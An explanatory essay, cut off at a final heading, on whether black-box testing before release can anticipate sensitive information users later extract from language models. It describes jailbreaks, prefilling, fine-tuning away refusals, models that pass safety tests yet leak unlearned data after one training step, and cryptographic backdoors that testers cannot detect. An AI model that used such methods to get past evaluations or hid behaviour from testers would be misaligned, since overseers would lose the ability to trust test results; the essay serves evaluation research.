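# Whether black-box testing before release can anticipate sensitive information that later users will extract from an AI model

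## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, fragment by fragment, what should come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, and parts of that text, such as a private person's phone number or a page of a novel, can be recovered from the finished model. Developers train their models to decline requests for such material, and they test the result before release. Much of this is black-box testing, in which testers send the model inputs and see only its outputs. After release, many more people use the model, and they try things that the testers did not. Whether the testers can anticipate what those people will extract depends a good deal on what "anticipate" means.

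### How a model comes to hold information

Everything a model has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly its many small processing units act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes how developers set these weights. In the first main stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it predicts wrongly, an algorithm shifts the weights a little to make the right continuation more likely. Nobody enters facts one by one, and the model contains no list of them to check afterwards. But if a sentence appears often enough in the examples, the model can reproduce it word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

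*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested how repetition affects memorisation by training a family of models on ordinary web text with biographies, book passages and chat logs added, each between zero and 256 times. Text repeated the same number of times was memorised less strongly by a model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) than by one trained on 100 billion. Bigger models memorised text from fewer copies. Memorisation of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

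Suppose Ines Varga objects to a building project, and her home address ends up on four web pages: the council's list of objections and three sites that copied it. All four pages go into the training text of a new model. The *Hubble* results suggest that the model might not hold the address, because four copies are very little among the trillions of tokens that go into a commercial model, although commercial models can also be much larger than the ones Wei and colleagues trained. Assume that this model does hold it, meaning that some method can recover the address from the model itself.

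### Why refusal leaves the information in place

After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers reward the replies they want and penalise the ones they don't. This is where a model learns to refuse. Ask it where Ines Varga lives, and it now replies that it cannot share private addresses. But the training acted on the reply. Nothing in the procedure looks for the trace that the four pages left in the weights and takes it out. (Unlearning, a separate kind of training, does try to remove particular knowledge.)

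Models refuse only some jailbreak attempts, which is one sign that post-training does not delete the underlying knowledge. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If post-training had deleted the knowledge, jailbreaks could extract little of it.

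*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) examined this more directly by comparing 26 models' answers to opinion-survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa with those of real respondents. For one model, OLMo-3 32B, the researchers could test snapshots from successive stages of post-training. Its refusal rate on the 29 most sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it still gave did not fall. A model that refused exactly the questions it would get wrong might show the same pattern, so the researchers also read the scores that the models computed internally for each possible answer when they refused. Across the models, those scores matched the survey slightly better than the freely given answers did (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers suppressed the internal signal for refusal, the withheld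 answer appeared. The difference in agreement is small and did not hold on average across a wider set of questions, and survey opinions are a different kind of information from street addresses. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training deletes the information a model refuses to give.

### Four kinds of sensitive information

Sensitive information here means personal data, copyrighted text, hazardous knowledge, and facts that a developer has trained the model to withhold. A single item is easier to define for some of these kinds than for others.

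Personal data is the simplest case to judge, since an address is either right or wrong. For copyrighted text, evaluators must decide how much of a novel the model has to reproduce, and how exactly. Wei and colleagues found that the choice of measure changes the result. In one of their models, Wikipedia passages planted four times in the training data left a statistical trace, but a measure based on reproducing the text detected nothing until passages had been planted 16 times.

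Hazardous knowledge can hardly be divided into units. A recipe with one step missing may be useless to some readers but give others nearly everything they need. This is a practical concern for developers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

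Withheld facts can often be checked against a public record. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that frequently give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The same models occasionally answer correctly, which is the evidence that they hold the facts.

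### What testers do, and what they can see

Before release, testers run benchmarks, which are scored sets of fixed questions, and do red-teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the model fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with that model, gives a fair picture of this work at a large developer. OpenAI's testers used prompts representative of difficult conversations with real users. They also used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models, half of them from an attacker whose output had not been used in training. In other tests, automated attackers held whole conversations with the model and adjusted to its replies. When an attacker had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

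All of these tests score the model's reply, so a refusal passes whether or not the model has stored Ines Varga's address. The tests measure how well the safeguard works against the attacks tried, not what information the model has stored.

Outside testers usually have little time with a model before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside organisations had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access before launch is at the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks ahead.

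Black-box testers see less of the model than white-box testers, who have access to its weights or its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Charnock and colleagues put a "grey-box" level in between, where testers may see the probabilities of the model's next words, or fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) without receiving the weights. The boundary of "black-box" testing is also unclear. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) counts prefilling as a black-box method. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The tester only sends and receives text, but needs an interface that allows prefilling. Researchers disagree about how much access outside testers need, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024)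 argues for more.

### The gap

Let *U* be the set of sensitive items that users extract from a model within some period after its release. Let *E* be the set that testers elicited before release with the queries, days, techniques and access they had. The gap is *U* minus *E*, the items that users extracted and testers did not.

The information has to come from the model itself, so an address that a chatbot finds by searching the web does not count, and neither does a lucky guess. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model asked to continue the words "please send an email to" will almost always write something shaped like an email address, real or not. The paper therefore checks each output against the training text. Given 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, GPT-J-6B, an older open model, produced 374 distinct addresses that were in its training data.

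The gap also leaves out information that the model holds and the testers missed but no user extracts. If nobody ever extracts Ines Varga's address, it stays outside *U* and so outside the gap. If the testers missed it and a user first extracts it in the seventh month after release, it belongs to the one-year gap but not the six-month gap. If the testers found it and a user extracted it despite the developer's attempt to block it, the safeguard failed, but the address is not in the gap because the testers had anticipated it.

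For personal data, the gap in this strict sense could easily be enormous. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimated in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that the Pile, a public collection of training text, contains about 12.6 million email addresses. No test team will elicit every address that a model has memorised, so if anticipating meant listing each item in advance, the answer would be no, and not very informative.

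### Three things "anticipate" can mean

In the most demanding sense, testers anticipate an extraction by finding the item itself, for example by getting the model to print Ines Varga's address. In a weaker sense, they show that the model holds information of that kind, for example by getting it to print another private person's address. In a third sense, they estimate how much of this information the model holds.

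A test can miss a particular person's information and still show what kind of information a model holds and how often a given method extracts it. Suppose testers pick 500 home addresses from pages they know are in the training text, give the model the words that precede each one, and recover 30. They have not found the address of anyone outside those 500, but they have shown that the model holds home addresses, and they can estimate that this method recovers roughly 6% of those in the training text. A developer could act on these findings without knowing whose addresses later users might extract.

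Subramani and colleagues ran a test of this form. They prompted Pythia-6.9b, an older open model, with up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The rate was nearly 20% for email addresses and under 5% for phone numbers, so an estimate for one type of personal data is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

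Such a test needs the training text, which outside testers seldom get. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes this as "outside-the-box" access, which it describes as highly limited. Without the training text, testers can still collect outputs that look like personal data and check them against public records, but they cannot easily tell what fraction of the extractable personal data they have found.

An estimate also applies only to the technique that produced it. Subramani and colleagues recovered less when they used shorter stretches of preceding text. Wei and colleagues found that when the prompt supplied most of a planted biography, one model filled in the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after just 16 copies, while a prompt with only the person's name did much worse. They also planted chat logs and tested whether models could match usernames to descriptions of the people behind them.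 The models did about as well as chance when they had to pick the right description for a username from ten options. When the task was to pick the right username for a description, again from ten options, the best model was correct 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. Testers who had tried only the first task would have reported no sign that the models had memorized the link.

The amount of sensitive information that testers extract from a model is a lower bound on what can be extracted. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) makes the same point about behavioural tests in general, and its list of unsolved problems includes how to tell whether an evaluation has found most of a system's vulnerabilities.

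### Four ways a later technique can be new

The testers asked the model for Ines Varga's address by name, got refusals, and moved on. A year later, someone extracted the address using a technique that was new to the testers. It could have been new to them for quite different reasons.

- **Published but not tried.** The user pasted in the top of the council's list of objections and let the model continue. Researchers had described this method years earlier. The testers could have used it and did not.
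- **Invented after release.** Somebody discovered a trick that no one had thought of when the testers did their work. Such tricks can be very simple. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around safety training.
- **Dependent on access the testers lacked.** The developer published the weights, and the user fine-tuned the refusals away. Testers with only a text interface could not have done the same. They might have come close, though, because some developers lend black-box testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse.
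- **Dependent on many more queries.** The user ran an ordinary prompt a hundred thousand times. If each attempt has a chance *p* of producing the address, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in 10,000, testers who try 1,000 times have a chance of about 10%. For the user it is a near certainty.

Only a technique invented after release is new to everyone. The other failures depend on what the testers had read, what their contract with the developer allowed or what their budget covered, and in principle someone could have fixed each of them beforehand. So if users extract a great deal with methods published before release, that is evidence of how thoroughly this model's testers worked, but only weak evidence of what black-box testing could achieve.

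Testing before release is difficult mainly because testers do not know which small set of sensible inputs will turn out to matter. They also cannot try every input. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calculates that the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, can form about 10<sup>94</sup> different strings of 20 tokens, more than the estimated number of particles in the observable universe. That number does not settle whether testing can anticipate what users will extract, because almost all of those strings are gibberish and testers do not choose inputs at random.

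### What would show a large gap, and what a small one

A headline about a successful jailbreak shows very little by itself. Useful evidence requires a record, fixed before release, of what the testers elicited and estimated. Later techniques must then be applied to the same unchanged model, with a check that the extracted information is true and came from the model.

The gap would be large if, for example, testers reported no private addresses, or estimated that a few in a thousand were recoverable, and users extracted thousands of verified addresses within the year. This would count most heavily against black-box testing if the users' technique was invented after release and used only inputs and outputs, because it isn't obvious that more diligence or more access would have helped the testers.

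A small gap would mean that many people tried hard, with new techniques and a reason to succeed, and that nearly everything they extracted was already on the testers' list. A weaker result is probably the most anyone can hope for with personal data. In that case the individual items are new, but they are of kinds the testers had shown the model to hold, in about the amounts they had estimated. Ines Varga's address would still be in the gap as defined, because the testers didn't find it, but they would have given the developer fair warning that the model held information of that kind.

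A lack of reports after release is poor evidence that testers missed little. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests, but they have no obligation to report it, and someone who extracts a stranger's address to harass her has good reason to keep quiet. Developers also sometimes replace a model before anyone has examined it closely. Charnock and colleagues want outside researchers to keep access to superseded models so that they can repeat old tests. That access would also let researchers try newer techniques on an older model and count what the original testers missed.

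## What can be proved about testing by inputs and outputs alone

Some limits of black-box testing follow from arithmetic and apply to every model. Others are theorems about models built to be as hard to test as possible, so it takes more care to work out what they imply about the model that contains Ines Varga's address.

### The arithmetic of rare outputs

Let ε be the probability that a test prompt drawn at random from some pool makes the model reveal a particular item. The probability that *m* independent prompts all miss the item is (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is approximately *e*<sup>−*m*ε</sup> when ε is small. If ε is one in a million, the chance that 100,000 prompts reveal nothing is *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing the item, (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> has to fall to 0.05, which takes about ln(20)/ε prompts, or 3 million.

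If users then send 100 million prompts from the same pool, the item will come out about 100 times. The chance that it never does is *e*<sup>−100</sup>, which is practically zero. So careful testers can honestly report that they found nothing and still have missed something that users will see many times.

The formula can also be used in reverse to limit how high the true rate could be. If *n* trials produce no bad outcome, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to eight sets of test prompts for AI models. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that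 the rate is probably below one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 would pass a test of that size 95% of the time. Test prompts also tend to come in families of paraphrases, which carry less information than independent prompts. If the 520 came in families of 25 with mildly correlated results (a correlation of 0.1), Kaur's correction would make them equivalent to about 150 independent prompts.

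Safety assurance for systems that could cause severe harm typically requires failure probabilities of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme. By the rule of 3/*n*, showing a rate that low would take 3 billion prompts without a failure. The reviewers conclude that black-box testing alone cannot provide this level of assurance.

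All of these figures assume that prompts are drawn at random, but good testers don't work that way. A random question about gardening has practically no chance of producing Ines Varga's address, while a prompt that contains the top of the council's list of objections might produce it one time in three. ε therefore depends as much on how the prompts are chosen as on the model. Kaur shows how much a good method helps. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single campaign that finds nothing lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Random prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far, if an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000. But testers can only know that their campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models if they have tried it on models known to be unsafe,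 and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish such a figure.

If the testers' pool contains no prompt that would extract the item, ε is zero and they cannot find it, however skilled they are and however many prompts they send. Kaur gives a short proof that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on harm in use unless one assumes something about how test prompts relate to users' prompts. Kaur also compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The comparison covered only ordinary use, however, and attackers' prompts may be much closer to the tests.

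Test prompts that the developer has already used in training are even weaker evidence. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proved that when the developer may have trained on the test prompts, scoring the model's answers to them gives an accurate estimate only if a fairly small set of inputs makes up nearly all of the distribution. Conversations with a chatbot are far more varied than that. Researchers can estimate the rates of some behaviors too rare to sample directly, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does, but the estimate applies only to the distribution of prompts they chose.

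### A condition that is rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava (2026) turned this mismatch between testing and use into a theorem in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. The theorem concerns a model that behaves badly when a prompt meets a hidden condition and behaves exactly as a safe model would on every other prompt. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time.

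Suppose that the council puts a language model behind the enquiry desk on its website. One prompt in ten there includes the opening lines of a planning document, and the model completes them with a home address from its training text. Among the testers' prompts, only one in a million looks like this. The theorem needs four quantities:

- *m* is the number of prompts that the tester sends.
- ε is the largest share of test prompts that can meet the condition, here one in a million.
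- δ is the smallest share of users' prompts that can meet it, here 0.1.
- *L* is the difference in average loss between prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't. Loss is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad a reply is. Here a reply scores 1 if it contains a private address and 0 if it does not, so *L* is 1.

A passive tester draws all *m* prompts from the test pool and then estimates the risk, meaning the average loss over users' prompts. Srivastava proves that, however the tester calculates the estimate, there is a model on which its average error is at least

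(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The proof compares a safe model with one that has the hidden condition. If none of the *m* prompts meets the condition, which happens with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, the tester gets the same record from both models and so makes the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so the estimate must be wrong by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them.

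With 100,000 prompts, the bound in the example is (0.1/4) × 0.905, or about 0.023. The true risk is 0% for the safe model and 10% for the other, and the tester's estimate must be off by an average of at least 2.3 percentage points for one of them. The smallest achievable error is about twice that, because the proof loses a factor of two. A tester who sees identical records from both models can do no better than report 5% and be wrong by 5 points either way. A tester who reports zero, as most people would after 100,000 clean replies, is right about the safe model but wrong by 10 points about the other. Three million prompts would lower the bound to about 0.1 points.

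The theorem's passive testers, however, sample from a fixed pool and know nothing about deployment, so they would have no reason to test what people might paste into a council website. Real testers usually know something about their users, as OpenAI's did.

### Testers who choose each query

A red-teamer reads each reply before writing the next prompt. To cover this case, Srivastava scatters the hidden condition across all possible inputs with a hash function, which assigns every input a number that looks random. The condition holds wherever that number falls below ε. Earlier misses then give no clue about where to look next. Each new query has a chance ε of meeting the condition, so *m* queries find it with probability at most *m*ε, and the worst-case average error is at least

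(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.0000002. It is this small because it no longer depends on δ. A condition scattered evenly over all inputs is, on average, as rare for users as for testers. Over 100 million user prompts, the unsafe model would reveal the address about 100 times, and the tester's forecast of that number would be off by at least about 22. That could matter a great deal to Ines Varga, but it is far less than what happened on the council website, where the testers saw no addresses and one user in ten saw one.

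Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, reached a similar limit by a different method. They hide the failures in a single unbroken run of inputs at a random position, and the tester has to estimate how many inputs fail. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If the estimate has to be correct to within 500, then by their formula even 270 million queries, each chosen using earlier answers, do not give a tester a two-in-three chance of success against every such model. Hiding the failures takes only two comparisons, which check whether an input is above one number and below another.

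In both constructions, the failing inputs are unrelated to anything the tester can observe elsewhere. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which they are related. A parity function outputs 1 if a chosen set of its input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if a tester knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random checks will miss a wrong one about once in a million times.

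A language model is presumably somewhere between these extremes. Testers can infer something about its behaviour on similar prompts from its behaviour on one, which is why red-teaming works at all, but nobody has proved how much. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions of this kind. The bounds rule out a general guarantee from black-box testing, but do not give the probability that a particular test has missed something.

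### Whether a new technique is like a secret key

Srivastava concludes from the weak adaptive bound that if testers can choose their queries freely, the condition can be far more common in use than in testing only when users have privileged information. Privileged information is information that helps users meet the condition and that testers lack.

The paper models this with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute in one direction and practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, *x* and π, and meets the condition when the function turns π into *x*. If each part is *n* bits long, a random pair meets the condition with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so for *n* = 128 a tester has practically no chance of finding one at random. Users have the secret, so they can compute a matching π for any *x*. Every one of their prompts can therefore meet the condition,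 and δ is 1. No tester with realistic computing power can tell the safe model from the unsafe one much better than chance.

The result also requires that testers cannot compute the function even in the easy direction. If they could, they would pick any π, calculate *x* and send the pair. But if testers can compute the function in neither direction, the cryptography adds very little, because a long random password that all the users knew and no tester did would have much the same effect.

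Most new jailbreaks differ from a password in that using them doesn't require a secret. The person who first put a harmful request into the past tense had no secret from the developer and found the trick by trying prompts, as testers can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction for image classifiers and similar programs. Anyone can potentially exploit a weakness that arises naturally in training, while exploiting a planted one requires the key. Testers could also find any trick that an ordinary user can find by experimenting, so the trapdoor theorem doesn't show that they must miss it. But the theorem also gives no reason to expect them to find it in the few days they usually have.

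Memorised text is a better match. The longest prompts that Subramani and colleagues used contained 80 tokens of the original text, which nobody would guess by chance. This hardly matters for Ines Varga, because the council's list is public and testers can copy it as easily as anyone. But if a private message leaked into the training text, the people who wrote and received it would know its opening words, and outside testers wouldn't. Those people would have something like a key to that message, and a tester would need the training text to get the same advantage.

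Users who can fine-tune a model have a different advantage, because they can change the model itself. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) that no amount of black-box testing can certify how a model will behave after even one further step of training. Their proof uses two neighbouring layers, which multiply the signal first by a matrix *W*<sub>1</sub> and then by a matrix *W*<sub>2</sub>. Replacing these with *A*<sup>−1</sup>*W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>*A*, for any invertible matrix *A*, leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel out, so no black-box test can detect the difference. But the effect of a training step depends on the individual matrices. With a suitable *A*, one step on harmless examples makes the model produce an output that its developer has forbidden.

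Bakman and colleagues also trained real language models to behave in this way. The models passed standard tests of jailbreak safety and unlearning, but after a single training step on harmless data, they answered harmful requests and leaked the information they were supposed to have unlearned. The models were produced by deliberate adversarial training, and *Hair-Trigger Alignment* does not claim that ordinary training does the same.

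### Looking inside the model, and knowing its users

Srivastava's paper also includes a more hopeful result for white-box testers. They use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and judges whether the hidden condition holds. Let α<sub>1</sub> be the share of prompts meeting the condition that the probe flags, and α<sub>0</sub> the share of other prompts that it correctly leaves alone. The quality of the probe is γ = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the risk to within *r*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, the paper gives a sufficient sample size of

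(18/(γ²*r*²)) ln(12/η)

prompts from deployment, and as many again from the test pool. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a good probe (γ = 0.8) needs about 62,000 of each. A poor one (γ = 0.2) needs nearly a million. Neither figure depends on ε, and Srivastava concludes that white-box probing gets around the barrier that black-box testers face.

This is doubtful, partly because the theorem assumes that the hidden condition is a simple yes or no, that a probe for it already exists, and that testers know how accurate the probe is. Testers who don't know what they are looking for would struggle to train a probe. The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in general. For example, if every reply has a loss of 0.5, and the probe has α<sub>0</sub> = 0.9 and α<sub>1</sub> = 0.6, the formula estimates the loss on prompts that meet the condition as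 0.8 instead of 0.5.

A larger problem is that the white-box tester receives a sample of users' real prompts, which the black-box tester never gets. Given the same sample, a black-box tester could simply run the prompts through the model and score the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result that the paper itself relies on, about 740 prompts would then give the same accuracy without any probe. So the advantage in this theorem comes from knowing what users will ask, and the theorem is no evidence that access to the model's internals helps. (It may well help for other reasons, for example by revealing information that no prompt in the sample brings out.)

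Wu and colleagues prove a more useful result for testers who know the settings in which people will use a model, such as a council website, a school and a hospital, and roughly which prompts are common in each. These testers can test all the settings with one mixed pool of prompts and reweight the results. A prompt that is twice as common at the council as in the pool counts double in the council's estimate. If the settings share many prompts, the total number of tests depends mainly on how much they overlap and grows only slowly with the number of settings. Testers may have to test each setting separately if there is no overlap. This gives black-box testers a guarantee, but only for averages in settings they have thought of. An address that the model reveals once in a million prompts would be too rare to detect within the margin of error.

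### Backdoors that testers cannot find

The hidden condition discussed so far could have arisen by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues studied what a dishonest developer could do on purpose, and they produced the strongest negative result about black-box testing. Their method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge one.

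The developer trains a normal classifier and adds a signature checker, which treats part of every input as a message and part as a signature. On almost every input the signature is invalid, and the classifier answers as usual. When the signature is valid, the checker replaces the classifier's answer with whatever output the developer wants. A tester who found a single input on which this model differs from the original classifier would have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no tester with realistic computing power can do that, however they choose their queries.

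The paper deals with classifiers, but in principle a signature could also unlock a stored address in a language model. A tester with access to the weights might notice the signature checker and know that something was wrong, but still could not produce an input that sets it off. In this respect the construction is stronger than Srivastava's, where a tester who read the function out of the model could trigger the condition at once.

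Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from testers who have all the weights and the training data. Those results apply to networks with a single layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which the weights of a trained commercial model do not follow. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended the idea to deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). In their construction, a dishonest developer changes only the random numbers in the first layer, and the resulting model is statistically so close to an honest one that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The first layer has to stay random throughout training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the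 developer make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is quite different from making a model release stored text.

These proofs show that a dishonest developer could defeat inspection of some kinds of network, but they do not make white-box testing useless on an honest developer's language model. A more general result in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) supports the same conclusion. When computing power is limited, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the function the model computes, but defense becomes impossible if the model can contain obfuscated programs, which run normally although nobody can work out what they do.

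*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) showed that an attacker who can only tamper with the labels on training examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on a set of labelled examples gives the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker cannot use examples to install it.

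Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard. The argument does not apply to the signature checker of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the developer builds it directly into the model.

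Kaneko's result makes it less likely that honest developers' models contain hidden conditions as hard to find as those in the theorems. These models also learn their behaviour from examples, so they are unlikely to acquire a general rule of cryptographic strength by accident. Rote memory is a possible exception, because a model can memorise a long random string and the text that followed it. Unlike black-box testers, Kaneko's defender also has the weights and a supply of prompts already sorted by whether they trigger the behaviour. No such prompts exist before release for a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet.

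## Measurements of facts a model recognises but does not produce

The models in those theorems were designed to hide information. An ordinary model may also contain facts that it practically never outputs, even though nobody hid them. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how many such facts there are, mostly using harmless ones, such as who wrote a book, because the answers are easy to check.

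### A definition of hidden knowledge

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. The model may have guessed correctly, or it may have given a wrong answer while ranking the right one almost as high. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates correct answers from plausible incorrect ones. Each correct answer to a question is paired with each incorrect one, and *K*, the measure of knowledge, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

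*K* depends on the score. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the question is which street Ines Varga lives in. The correct answer is Alder Road, and there are three wrong answers. The numbers below are invented.

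| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Road (correct) | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Station Road | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Mill Lane | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Church Street | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| ***K*** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **1** |

Someone who asked this model the question 1,000 times would get Station Road about 400 times and Alder Road about once. The best external score gives a *K* of 2/3 and the probe gives 1, a relative gap of 50%. A gap like this on one question could be due to chance, so the definition compares averages.

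### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another model marked each one against a reference answer. For 64% of questions the reference answer never came up, so the researchers added it to the sampled answers.

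They tried three external scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when prompted to evaluate it. Their internal score was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations. They trained it on 2,000 separate questions, after removing any that overlapped with the test.

The probe gave a higher average *K* than all three external scores for every model and every relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer.

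Luck is an unlikely explanation for the 9%, because the lists were so long that a random ranking would seldom put the true answer first. The paper's counts for the spouse questions work out at roughly 220 different answers per question. However, when an answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, the rule of 3/*n* implies only that its chance per attempt is probably below 0.3%. A user who asked far more often might still see it, mixed in with a great many wrong answers.

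One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge proposed answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 98%. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. Either answer, tested alone, would therefore have been classed as probably wrong.

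### Whether the probe reads knowledge or adds it

The probe's training data did not include the test facts, so the probe cannot have stored them, but it could have learned a general rule about what correct answers look like. For example, married couples often share a surname, and a probe that had learned this would rank many true spouses highly even if the model contained no information about the marriages.

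Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how large such an effect can be in a different task, in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their probe reached 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own.

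A probe might also track what the model would accept as true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected correct answers that a model rejected when asked to check them and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu had fitted directions in the activations to separate correct from incorrect answers, but these directions often ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu chose these cases for the conflict, and in ordinary use a model's judgement agrees with the truth more often. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that detectors based on internal signals did little better than chance on errors that arose from real associations (AUC of 0.48 to 0.69 for Llama). The BMW answer to the Volvo question looks like an error of this kind.

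The best evidence that probes detect something specific to a model comes from *Masked by Consensus* (2026), in which Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used either that model's activations or a different model's activations on the same question. Both kinds worked about equally well overall, presumably because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. This is as expected if each model has stored a somewhat different set of facts, but the effect is small, and predicting whether a model will answer correctly is easier than picking out the answer.

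Some of the 40% gap may come from the probe detecting plausible answers rather than facts the model holds, and nobody has established how much. Checking whether the facts appear in the training text would help to settle this, since a model is unlikely to hold a fact that was absent from it. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies in this area rarely make this check.

### Whether a better output-based score would close the gap

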